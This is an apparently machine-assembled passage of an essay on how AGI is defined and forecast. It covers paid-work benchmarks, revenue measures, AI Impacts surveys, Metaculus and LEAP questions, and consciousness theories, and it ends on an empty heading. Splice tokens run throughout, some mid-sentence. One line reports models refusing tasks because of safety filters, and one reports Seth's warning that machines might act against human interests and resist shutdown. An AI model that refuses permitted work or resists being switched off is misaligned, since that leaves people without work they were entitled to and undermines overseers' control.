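Some researchers choose tasks that somebody would pay for rather than tasks that are easy to time. For GDPval, released in September 2025, OpenAI asked experienced professionals to supply tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing plan. The 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and judge whether it is better, worse or as good. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work at least as good as the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. By December, OpenAI reported about 71 per cent for GPT-5.2.

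The Remote Labor Index, released by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety in October 2025, consists of 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed, including product animations, architectural plans and video games. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. Manus, the best agent at launch, produced acceptable work for 2.5 per cent of the projects.

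These launch results are a month apart, and both tests are meant to represent work of economic value. Much of the difference comes from their designs. GDPval gives the model a complete brief and the relevant files and asks for a document or something similar, which is what language models do best. Many of the freelance projects need several kinds of media that must fit together, and a single corrupt file can make the whole delivery worthless. A forecast that AI will do "half of paid remote work" could therefore have looked nearly fulfilled or decades away that autumn, depending on the test. Neither launch result reflects the abilities of late 2026 models.

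A newer test shows that paid work has not become easy for AI models. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scores 12 per cent on tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. They think it is a mistake for a test to follow each sector's share of the economy, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the most capable models bring high returns. That may be good advice for an investor, but it removes much of the breadth that a forecaster of general capability needs under the working definition.

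Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a report from a Turkish technology site, lists the scores and costs. Claude Opus 5.5 came first at 12 per cent, with an average cost of $51.41 a task, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came second at 10.9 per cent and $16.29. Dividing cost by success rate gives about $430 per completed task for Opus and about $150 for Gemini, so Gemini completes more tasks for the money. GPT-6 Astra came third, but it ranks first excluding three fields in which safety filters made models refuse some of the work. Every model scored zero in law.

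Tests of paid work also leave out unpaid tasks. A person who could do only paid work would strike most people as oddly limited, but these tests would not detect that limitation. OpenAI has built a separate benchmark for everyday tasks such as budgeting, finding a kindergarten and caring for a relative. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* gives Astra's score as 80 per cent, compared with 49.3 per cent for GPT-5.2.

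### What revenue and wages track

A more direct approach is to ignore tests and look at what people pay for AI. Lewis thinks economic indicators are perhaps the least bad summary of progress, because people care about them for their own sake. It would obviously matter if unemployment doubled, whereas a score of 300 on Epoch AI's index would need explaining. He doesn't claim that money measures capability. Customers may pay a lot for an upgrade that makes a model only slightly better, because the price they will pay depends on what the upgrade is worth to them.

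Spending inside OpenAI shows that the money spent on AI can rise faster than its capability. At list prices, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, 62 per cent more than in September. Among the heaviest users, the figure roughly doubled in that month, to $23,000. Nobody attributes this to the models becoming twice as capable in a month. Researchers found more uses for them, and probably let more agents run at once. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power. That answer would change if computing power became scarcer, even if the agents stayed the same.

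Effects on productivity are also hard to interpret. While METR's time horizon rose from about one hour to about five, its studies of programmers found effects on productivity ranging from a loss of about 20 per cent to an uncertain gain of about 20 per cent. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, yet METR put the company's rate of progress at roughly double. The two figures measure different things, and someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

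Wages depend on supply as well as ability. If AI learns to translate contracts as well as a professional, the price of a translated contract will fall, so the same work will be worth less in dollars. Total revenue can still rise if the lower price attracts enough new customers. Revenue also depends on competition, subsidies and how quickly firms reorganise their work, so it can rise for years after a model stops improving, or stay low despite a model's capability if no product uses it yet.

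Projections in money need as much care as projections in hours. A reader of Lewis's essay calculated that if Anthropic's revenue keeps growing as it has, it will equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years. A question about whether that revenue will pass a given figure by a given date is easy to resolve from the company's accounts, and studying customers and prices as well as the models would help a forecaster answer it.

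## Definitions used in forecasting questions and expert surveys

Most people who ask when AI will reach human level want to know about its abilities. A question about ability needs a written criterion, unlike a question about a company's revenue, which can be settled from its accounts. The wording can move the forecast by decades. The clearest evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, which asked researchers from the same pool two versions of the question.

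### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Some forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast when "full automation of labor" would exist, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about what is feasible, not what employers adopt.

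Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation (machines beating people at every occupation) should come no later than high-level machine intelligence (machines beating people at every task). Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation only by 2116. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents can't explain the 69-year gap.

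The gap has appeared in all four surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 figure for occupations, a 50% chance within 122 years.

| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. About 10 per cent of the 19,874 people invited replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report that also gives the survey's dates. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Respondents answered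 before GPT-5 existed, so the 2042 figure does not measure expert opinion in late 2026.

These years come from an average across respondents, not from a typical respondent's answer. Each person paired three years with three probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set of answers and then averaged the curves. If one researcher thinks there is a 90 per cent chance by 2047 and another thinks 10 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, although neither thinks the odds are even. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that both fitting and combining the curves require judgement calls.

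Forecasts depend on the form of the question, even when the definition stays the same. Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and supplied the years. The other half received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. For machines that can do every task, the forecasts reached a 50 per cent chance in 17 years among respondents who supplied years and in 34 among those who supplied probabilities. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. They would have reported a date of about 2040 from the first form alone, or about 2057 from the second.

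They don't know what causes the gap between tasks and occupations either, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so respondents could have given later dates for occupations because they feared a war or a similar disaster. That is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The combined forecast for every task is a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047, or about 30 per cent by 2037 if the probability rises steadily. For every occupation, it is 10 per cent by 2037. If disruption explained the whole difference, respondents would have to think it had about a two-in-three chance of stopping progress within 14 years.

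The order of the questions is a better candidate. Before dating full automation, people dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought about the most stubborn job is likely to take "all occupations" literally, while someone asked about "every task" may picture an ordinary day at a desk. Respondents may also have associated occupations with physical work, or dated the adoption of AI despite the instructions. (The most common kind of job they named as one of the last was in computing and mathematics, where AI has since made some of its largest gains.)

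The random assignment shows that the wording changes the answer, but not which date is closer to what the researchers believe about AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods calls the forecasts rough estimates and advises against acting on the exact numbers.

### Metaculus's two lists of tests

A definition that requires AI to do "every task" also provides no procedure for determining when AI has met it. Metaculus, a website that scores people on their forecasts, uses named tests instead. Each of its two best-known questions about general AI requires one system to meet four conditions. The system must be unified, so developers can't bundle four specialised programs together. For example, it must be able to explain its answers and describe the game it is playing.

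*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020) is the easier question. One of its conditions is that a system pass the kind of Turing test required for the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest last held in 2019. No program ever won that medal. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges talk by text with a person and a machine for five minutes, and the judges picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73 per cent of the time. This arguably meets the condition, but because the contest no longer runs, someone has to decide whether five minutes is enough. The test gives some evidence of generality because judges can ask about anything, though they can cover little in a short chat.

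The system must also score at least 90 per cent on WinoGrande, which tests the ability to work out what a pronoun refers to, or on a similar test. GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent in 2023, and much stronger models have appeared since, so current systems almost certainly have this narrow ability.

The system must also reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in 2023, around the 89th percentile. However, the system must work from images of the pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. The limit on training data makes the exam a better test of reasoning because it reduces what the system can recall. But a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten exams, and developers rarely publish their training data, so it is hard to confirm that a current model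 meets the condition.

Finally, the system must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. That is about 22 million frames, whereas earlier programs needed billions to explore the rooms. This condition seems to be the main one delaying resolution, because no leading developer has set out to demonstrate it. There is little reason to think the best models would fail. GPT-6 Astra mastered nearly all the games in ARC-AGI-3 when its reasoning was preserved between moves. Those games test learning much more broadly than *Montezuma's Revenge* does, and any large model's training data includes guides to *Montezuma's Revenge*. The best models might still fail, since *Montezuma's Revenge*, unlike the ARC-AGI-3 games, requires well-timed jumps.

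The forecast date now seems to depend more on the tests than on AI's ability. The median on Metaculus was 19 April 2027 in August 2025, 17 October 2027 two months later, and 23 August 2028 by 26 July 2026. That is a delay of 16 months in less than a year, during which models improved on almost every benchmark. The delay would be strange if people were forecasting only what AI can do, but they may also have come to doubt that anyone will run the tests soon, or that Metaculus will accept the results.

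The harder question, about the "first general AI system", has a copy on the play-money prediction market Manifold. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, at least some humans can meet every condition. One condition is that the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send text, images and audio and are told to ask hard questions that expose the machine. No system has publicly passed such a test. Of the eight conditions in the two questions, the Turing test comes closest to testing generality, because two hours of adversarial questions can cover a great deal. It also tests imitation, since a system that answers too quickly or knows too much reveals that it is a machine. Companies train their assistants to say that they are AIs, so someone would have to prepare a system specially for the test.

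The system must average 90 per cent on MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects but uses only multiple-choice questions, and score at least 75 per cent in every subject. The best models passed 90 per cent on average in 2024. The minimum for each subject is a problem because some questions are faulty. Aryo Gema and colleagues reported in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that 57 per cent of the virology questions they checked contained errors. A system with perfect knowledge of virology could therefore fall below 75 per cent, while one that had memorised the faulty answers could pass.

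The system must also solve 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark from 2021, at the first attempt. Current models can very probably do this, since they solve much harder programming problems. But developers now use other benchmarks and seldom report results on APPS, so a qualifying score may appear only if someone runs the test to resolve the question. Like WinoGrande, APPS tests a single skill.

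The last condition is a physical task: given ordinary instructions and suitable robot hands, the system must assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent. No system has publicly done so, and this condition and the two-hour conversation are now delaying the question's resolution. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that robotics lags behind, so this definition could be harder to meet than doing remote jobs or helping with research. The task tests dexterity as much as generality, so a highly intelligent person with unsteady hands would fail it.

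80,000 Hours considers the question too easy in other ways, because it doesn't require working over long periods or coming up with new scientific ideas. A system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The date when a system first meets them could therefore be too late for a forecaster interested in office work and too early for one interested in scientific discovery.

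The median for the harder question was June 2033 in late October 2025, September 2032 in a March 2026 copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and October 2032 on Metaculus in July 2026. It moved slightly earlier while the date for the easier question moved later, so the gap between them fell from over five and a half years to about four. Manifold's copy shows 2036, but that is an expected year, an average that a small chance of a very late date can raise.

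### A panel's vote and an employer's choice

The Forecasting Research Institute uses the judgment of a panel to decide whether AGI exists. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts the panelists made in April and May 2026. They estimated the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which this will happen if it does.

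For this question, AGI is an AI system on sale to the public that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and the system may cost up to five times as much as the human labour. This is easier to meet than AI Impacts' "every task", because it leaves out physical work, allows some failures and doesn't require the machine to be cheaper. But the system has to beat very good professionals, and it doesn't count as AGI if it falls short in even one occupation.

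The median expert gives the vote an 80 per cent chance and, if it happens, expects it by 2050. Superforecasters give the same chance and a median year of 2047. Both years assume that the vote happens, which matters when comparing them with other forecasts. The experts' overall chance of a vote by 2050 is 40 per cent (50 per cent of 80 per cent). It reaches 50 per cent only in about 2057, judging by their conditional dates of 2050 for 50 per cent and 2065 for 75 per cent. This is a rough figure, because the medians of separate answers needn't describe any one person's view.

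A footnote in the same report describes AGI differently, as a system that outperforms the best human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This sets a higher bar for performance than the 90th percentile, but a lower bar for breadth than 90 per cent of the tasks in every occupation. Quoting the forecast date with the footnote's definition therefore changes the event being forecast.

The panel may also be too cautious about AI. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. This is evidence about the panel's judgement that doesn't depend on how anyone defines AGI, though one benchmark can't show that the 2050 forecast is wrong.

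Forecasts of a panel's opinion can be mistaken for forecasts of the event itself. Suppose every member expects that in 2030 about 30 per cent of the panel will describe progress as rapid and the rest will describe it as moderate. The average answer is 30 per cent, but that is not the probability members assign to rapid progress. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report and the post announcing it after a problem of this kind, which the blogger titotal analysed in detail. The AGI question avoids the mistake by asking for the probability that a majority of the panel will agree. However, the panel may never vote, because the institute planned LEAP to last three years and the median date is decades away.

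The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the automated coder, a milestone narrower than general capability. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The milestone matters to the project because automated coding could speed up AI research. The definition compares the value of people and machines, so it doesn't require a list of tasks.

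A reader of the project's blog objected that labour laws make layoffs a terrible measure, and suggested waiting until a company's spending on AI reaches some fraction of its payroll. The objection is less serious if the company only has to prefer the layoffs, not carry them out, but then outsiders can't observe the milestone. Spending is easier to check but might reach the threshold too soon. At October's rate, OpenAI's median researcher uses about $600,000 worth of AI in a working year, roughly what a very well-paid engineer earns, although the company's agents still fail at most tasks in some categories.

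### Telling words from the world

A looser definition that requires AI to perform "a wide range" of tasks rather than "every" task can bring the forecast date to the present. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the website Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AI would perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 per cent of this small sample thought such a system already existed and another 24.3 per cent expected one within two years.

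| Respondents | Criterion | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks, at the level of a well-trained person | Already here for 22%; middle answer three to five years away |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | Loebner-style Turing test, pronouns, SAT mathematics, one Atari game | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | Two-hour Turing test, MMLU, programming problems, model car | Median October 2032 |
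| 33 superforecasters, 2022 | Same definition as the row above | Median 25% chance by 2048 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | Even odds by 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Panel majority agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every desk occupation | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Same vote | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
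| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Even odds by 2098 |

These dates refer to different milestones, so their range of more than seventy years doesn't measure how much people disagree about AI. A researcher who says that AGI is already here and one who says that machines will master every occupation in 2098 could agree about every system that will be built between now and then.

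Comparing forecasts that differ in only one respect helps separate disagreement about definitions from disagreement about what will happen. In the latest AI Impacts survey, changing "task" to "occupation" moved the date by 56 years within the same pool of researchers. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters the same question, their answers differed by three years. The superforecasters of 2022 were much less optimistic than Metaculus's users are now, with the same definition, so those two groups do disagree about what will happen. But 80,000 Hours notes that Metaculus seems to attract people with an unusual interest in AI, and that the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT appeared. Some of the difference therefore comes from the four years of news between the two forecasts.

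Changes in forecasts over time are easier to interpret if the question wording stays fixed. In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved from 2060 to 2042 between 2022 and 2024, with almost identical questions. The pool of researchers grew from two publication venues to six in that time, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. Most of the 18-year shift therefore reflects a real change in what researchers expect of AI. Changes in individuals' public forecasts are harder to interpret. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, which collects forecasts that people revised between 2023 and 2026, notes that definitions differ from one person to the next and that some people change their own, so a revised forecast may only reflect a change in what the forecaster means by AGI.

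Many comparisons between forecasts can't separate disagreements about AI from differences in definition. LEAP's experts give a date 18 years later than the one Metaculus's users give for the harder question. Metaculus's users may be more optimistic, or beating nearly all professionals in every desk job may be much harder than assembling a model car. To find out, both groups could forecast when the same hypothetical system will arrive, such as one that does 95 per cent of desk work better than most professionals but can't run a trial or calm an angry client. If their dates differ, the groups disagree about AI and not only about definitions.

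### Choosing a criterion

A definition that requires several conditions is met only when the last of them is. Suppose each of four conditions has an 80 per cent chance of being true by 2030. The chance that all four will be true is 41 per cent (0.8⁴) if they are independent, and 80 per cent if they always occur together. Forecasters using such a list should therefore focus on the condition most likely to be met last. In Metaculus's two questions, that appears to be playing an Atari game on one list and either assembling a model car or passing a long imitation game on the other.

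If a definition requires AI to do most tasks rather than all of them, one odd task can't hold up the result, but the question must then include a complete list of tasks and the share required. The AI Futures Project defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as top human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks", and another reader of its blog complained that it never specifies how many that is. A 2019 survey made the list, the share and the human standard explicit. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), machines had to outperform the median human paid to do the task on more than 90 per cent of the tasks in O\*NET, a database of occupations and the tasks they involve. Testing thousands of tasks would be expensive, so a question that uses this definition should also specify how examiners will draw a sample.

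Fixed tests prevent anyone from moving the threshold after a system has reached it, but they age badly. Since 2020, a contest used in Metaculus's tests has stopped running, and the tests' answer keys and training-data rule have proved troublesome. A panel can disregard a faulty answer key and notice when a high score doesn't carry over to real work, but it can also raise its standards after every success or disagree about the same evidence. Metaculus allows some judgement by letting its questions resolve on a credible statement from a developer, or on a vote by the question's author and two experts, so the date of "weakly general AI" may depend on whether a company claims to have achieved it.

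The criteria that are easiest to check are often the least relevant. An MMLU score takes an afternoon to compute but is weak evidence of whether a system can do a job. Comparing the system with professionals in every desk occupation would give much better evidence, but would take a large study. Easily checked criteria suit a forecasting tournament with money at stake, while a government planning for unemployment needs something closer to the occupational comparison. Question writers can reduce this conflict by naming an organisation to run the tests, setting aside money for the work, and stating what happens to the question if a test is no longer available.

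Forecasters could also answer several questions together, such as one based on a fixed test, one on a panel's verdict, and one on the share of paid work that machines can do. The gaps between a person's answers would show how far she thinks the test is from the outcomes that matter. AI Impacts could try this by showing both of its definitions to every respondent. If the 56-year gap between researchers' forecasts for tasks and occupations closed, it would have come mostly from the wording. If it remained, they would have to explain what they expect to happen in those years.

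## Why these definitions leave consciousness out

A machine could meet every criterion that forecasters use for general AI while people still disagreed about whether it feels anything. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth treats intelligence and consciousness as different properties. Intelligence concerns what a system can do, as when an ant learns its way home across a desert. Consciousness concerns whether there is "something it is like" to be the system, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, as there probably is for a bat but not for a stone.

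Every measure described so far scores only what a system does. The Legg–Hutter measure adds up rewards, ARC-AGI-3 counts moves, and METR checks whether the finished work passes. Even the criteria that seem to concern a system's inner life are tested through its behaviour. Burnell and colleagues include metacognition, a system's knowledge of its own thinking. An examiner can test this by checking whether the system is right 80 per cent of the time when it claims to be 80 per cent sure. In a long Turing test, a judge might ask about a bereavement, and the machine does well if the judge finds its answer convincing, whether or not it has ever felt grief.

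### The reasons for scoring results

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing (1950) replied that on the strictest version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same applies to other people, so each of us could be sure only of our own mind. He wrote that we usually avoid arguing about this by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks."

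Turing then imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a long run of such answers as an easy contrivance. He expected most people who held Jefferson's view to give it up rather than doubt that other people think.

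People who doubt that a machine has feelings have a reply that Turing didn't discuss. We believe that other people have feelings partly because their brains and bodies resemble ours. A computer lacks this resemblance, so someone can consistently doubt its feelings without doubting a neighbour's. But Turing's case for his test doesn't depend on whether this reply succeeds. He granted that consciousness is mysterious but didn't think the mystery had to be solved before anyone could answer his question about the game. A forecaster can likewise say that it doesn't have to be solved before answering a question about software tasks.

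Legg and Hutter give a more general reason. They want to build powerful and flexible machines, so consciousness matters to them only if it affects performance in some well-defined environment. If it helps, conscious agents will earn more reward and score higher, so the formula doesn't need a separate term for it. If it has no measurable effect, it is irrelevant to their aim, though they note that it could still exist. They add that if someone proved that no feasible machine could score above some limit, and people scored above it, then people would have an incomputable element, perhaps consciousness, that makes a practical difference.

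Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out for mostly practical reasons. The first of their six principles for defining AGI is to focus on capabilities, not processes, and they class consciousness and sentience (the ability to have feelings) as processes. Scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious, so a forecasting question that required consciousness could stay unresolved for decades after the machine had taken over most office work. Requirements about how a system works can also turn out to be unnecessary. In 1997 Mark Gubrud defined AGI partly as rivalling the human brain in complexity and speed, but language models have since become very capable without learning the way people do. Burnell and colleagues also score what a system accomplishes, not how it does so, which keeps their tests from favouring one design.

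Evidence about mechanism can still improve a forecast, even when the forecast is about results. The AI researcher Ricardo Gudwin thinks that testing behaviour isn't enough and wants to examine a system's architecture as well. Ignoring mechanism suits Legg and Hutter's measure because it covers every computable environment and so counts every failure. A real test covers a few hundred tasks, so a system that memorised the answers can get the same score as one that worked them out, and the two can then do very differently on the next task. Morris and colleagues say in a footnote that progress in interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, may make it possible to measure process.

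### The Chinese room

The best-known objection to judging a mind by its outputs is in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to send out in response to the symbols that come in. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running a program also just follows rules about symbols, so Searle concludes that running the right program isn't enough for understanding.

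The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six replies. According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. More examples of the room's answers can't settle the disagreement, because both sides already assume the answers are perfect.

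For the same reason, the argument doesn't affect a forecast of outputs. If the forecast is that by 2030 a machine will answer written questions in Chinese as well as an educated native speaker, a machine that worked like Searle's room would fulfill it. Searle directed the argument at "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. He said he had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers to simulate thought and study the mind.

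The room in Searle's argument makes no mistakes, so the argument doesn't support the further conclusion people sometimes draw, that a system without understanding must eventually make them. Some systems may still fail in this way. A rulebook finished last year, for example, might have no good answer to a question about slang invented last week. An examiner can easily test for this by asking about new slang, and a machine that answers wrongly will score lower. Legg and Hutter similarly say that if understanding does affect performance, their measure is partly a measure of understanding.

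The word "reason" in the working definition could still cause disagreement, because someone who thinks reasoning requires understanding will deny that the room reasons. But a forecaster only needs to know which unfamiliar problems a system solved, and the two can still agree on that.

### Whether a capability could require consciousness

Some scientists think consciousness has a function. According to global workspace theory, which goes back to the psychologist Bernard Baars, the brain contains many specialised systems that work in parallel without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel, the workspace, from which all the other systems can read it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, write that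 being conscious of something is "nothing more, nothing less" than this, so a machine could do it too. If they are right and flexible reasoning needs a workspace, any machine that reasons flexibly is conscious in this sense.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) tests part of this idea on the company's own model, Claude. For each word in the model's vocabulary, researchers looked for the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word later. They call these patterns together the J-space. It accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity and holds a few dozen concepts at a time. When Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the pattern for "spider" became active, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from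 8 to 6.

They then removed the most active contents of the J-space throughout a text. Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero, and it did worse at summaries and rhyming poems than a much smaller, intact model.

This is good evidence that multi-step reasoning in Claude depends on something like a workspace, because when the researchers changed the patterns, the results changed too. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, replicated some of the findings on another model. The experiments don't show that every possible system needs a workspace to reason or, as Anthropic acknowledges, that having one involves feeling anything. Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark but urge caution about comparing Claude with people,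 because it has no body and no lasting memory of events, and largely lacks the self-sustaining activity that keeps a thought going in the brain.

Global workspace theory could affect a forecast if the forecaster believed that developers had no idea how to build a workspace, and so expected machines to keep failing at multi-step problems. But Anthropic says that the J-space emerged during training without anyone designing it. In any case, a capability test doesn't need a separate item for the workspace, because a machine that needs one and lacks it will fail the multi-step problems.

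Other theories separate consciousness from capability. In the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how much the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, which is measured by Φ (phi). If a network with feedback loops runs for a fixed number of steps, engineers could in principle build a second network that gives the same output for every input but in which signals travel only forwards. The two networks would score the same on every test of capability. The first could have a high Φ, but the second would have a Φ of zero, so under the theory only the first could be conscious.

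Critics of the theory see this as a defect. The second network would claim to be conscious as convincingly as the first, and no experiment on their behaviour could support the theory's claim that only one of them is. A defender can reply that behaviour is not the right evidence. Forecasting capability doesn't require settling this dispute, since the two networks would do the same work, but adding consciousness to a definition of AGI would require choosing a theory first. Seth notes that an influential 2023 review of AI consciousness, by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, considers only theories on which the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, and that the review states that its conclusions depend on this assumption.

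### Seth's argument that people conflate the two

Seth thinks people expect consciousness to arrive with intelligence because the two go together in humans. He blames three biases: treating the human case as the model for all others, thinking of humans as special, and projecting human qualities onto things that resemble us. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he notes that many people have wondered whether chatbots are conscious, but as far as he knows nobody has claimed this for the protein program AlphaFold, although the underlying technology is similar. He concludes that people are swayed by language. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because chatbots also do far more kinds of task than AlphaFold, and people may be responding to that breadth.

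Some writing about AGI does conflate intelligence with consciousness. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) divides AGI into three levels and suggests that systems at the top level could show "the spark of self-consciousness", along with empathy and the ability to replace human developers. A forecaster could check whether a system can replace developers, but not whether it is self-conscious. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) claims that AGI will require consciousness, which it defines as being aware of surrounding stimuli and using that information in later decisions. A robot vacuum cleaner that remembers where furniture is arguably does this already. The claim is probably true under that definition, but it concerns a capability and doesn't address whether the machine has experiences.

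*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, lists intelligence and subjective experience as separate items, and describes intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do. Respondents chose which items they thought a being must have to count as sentient.

Seth concedes that intelligence and consciousness don't seem to be independent in practice. Feeling regret, rather than just disappointment, plausibly requires being able to reason about what would have happened after a different choice. Consciousness may also be useful, or even necessary, for some kinds of intelligence. But the two can still be measured separately, just as height and weight are, even though taller people tend to weigh more.

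His critics mostly attack a different claim, that consciousness depends on being alive. If it does, conscious AI is unlikely on present-day computers. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence*, another response, says it is very unlikely that anyone can place convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of. If the critics are right, a computer might be conscious, but a high test score still wouldn't establish that it was.

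### What the exclusion achieves and what it costs

Leaving consciousness out lets people who disagree about it bet on the same question and agree on who won. Seth doubts that current kinds of AI will become conscious, while Dehaene and Naccache think that Claude already has much of the functional architecture of conscious processing. They could still bet on whether a model will complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate by 2030.

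The main drawback of leaving consciousness out is that a capability score doesn't measure moral status, meaning whether a being's interests count for their own sake. Seth points out that a conscious AI would have moral status and might be able to suffer. A mouse would get no marks on MMLU, yet most people think that torturing one is wrong. GPT-5's AGI score of 57 per cent doesn't show how close it is to having interests, and a score of 100 per cent wouldn't show whether it had them. People might cause suffering without knowing it, or they might grant rights to machines that feel nothing. Seth warns that people might then be unable to switch off those machines when the machines act against human interests.

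A forecasting question about machine consciousness would need its own criterion, and no available test provides one. Forecasters could instead predict how a panel will vote, as in LEAP's question about AGI, but the panel could be wrong about whether the machine is conscious.

A lack of consciousness also doesn't imply a lack of ability. If a machine feels nothing, it follows that it will never run a laboratory only if running a laboratory requires consciousness, and that requirement needs its own evidence. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, though few people thought it was conscious. Turing suspected that many claims of the form "a machine will never do X" were disguised forms of the argument from consciousness. Language models can now do multi-step reasoning, so anyone who is certain that such reasoning requires consciousness has to either accept that the models are conscious or give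 up the requirement.

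## What a ceiling or a maximum means under each definition

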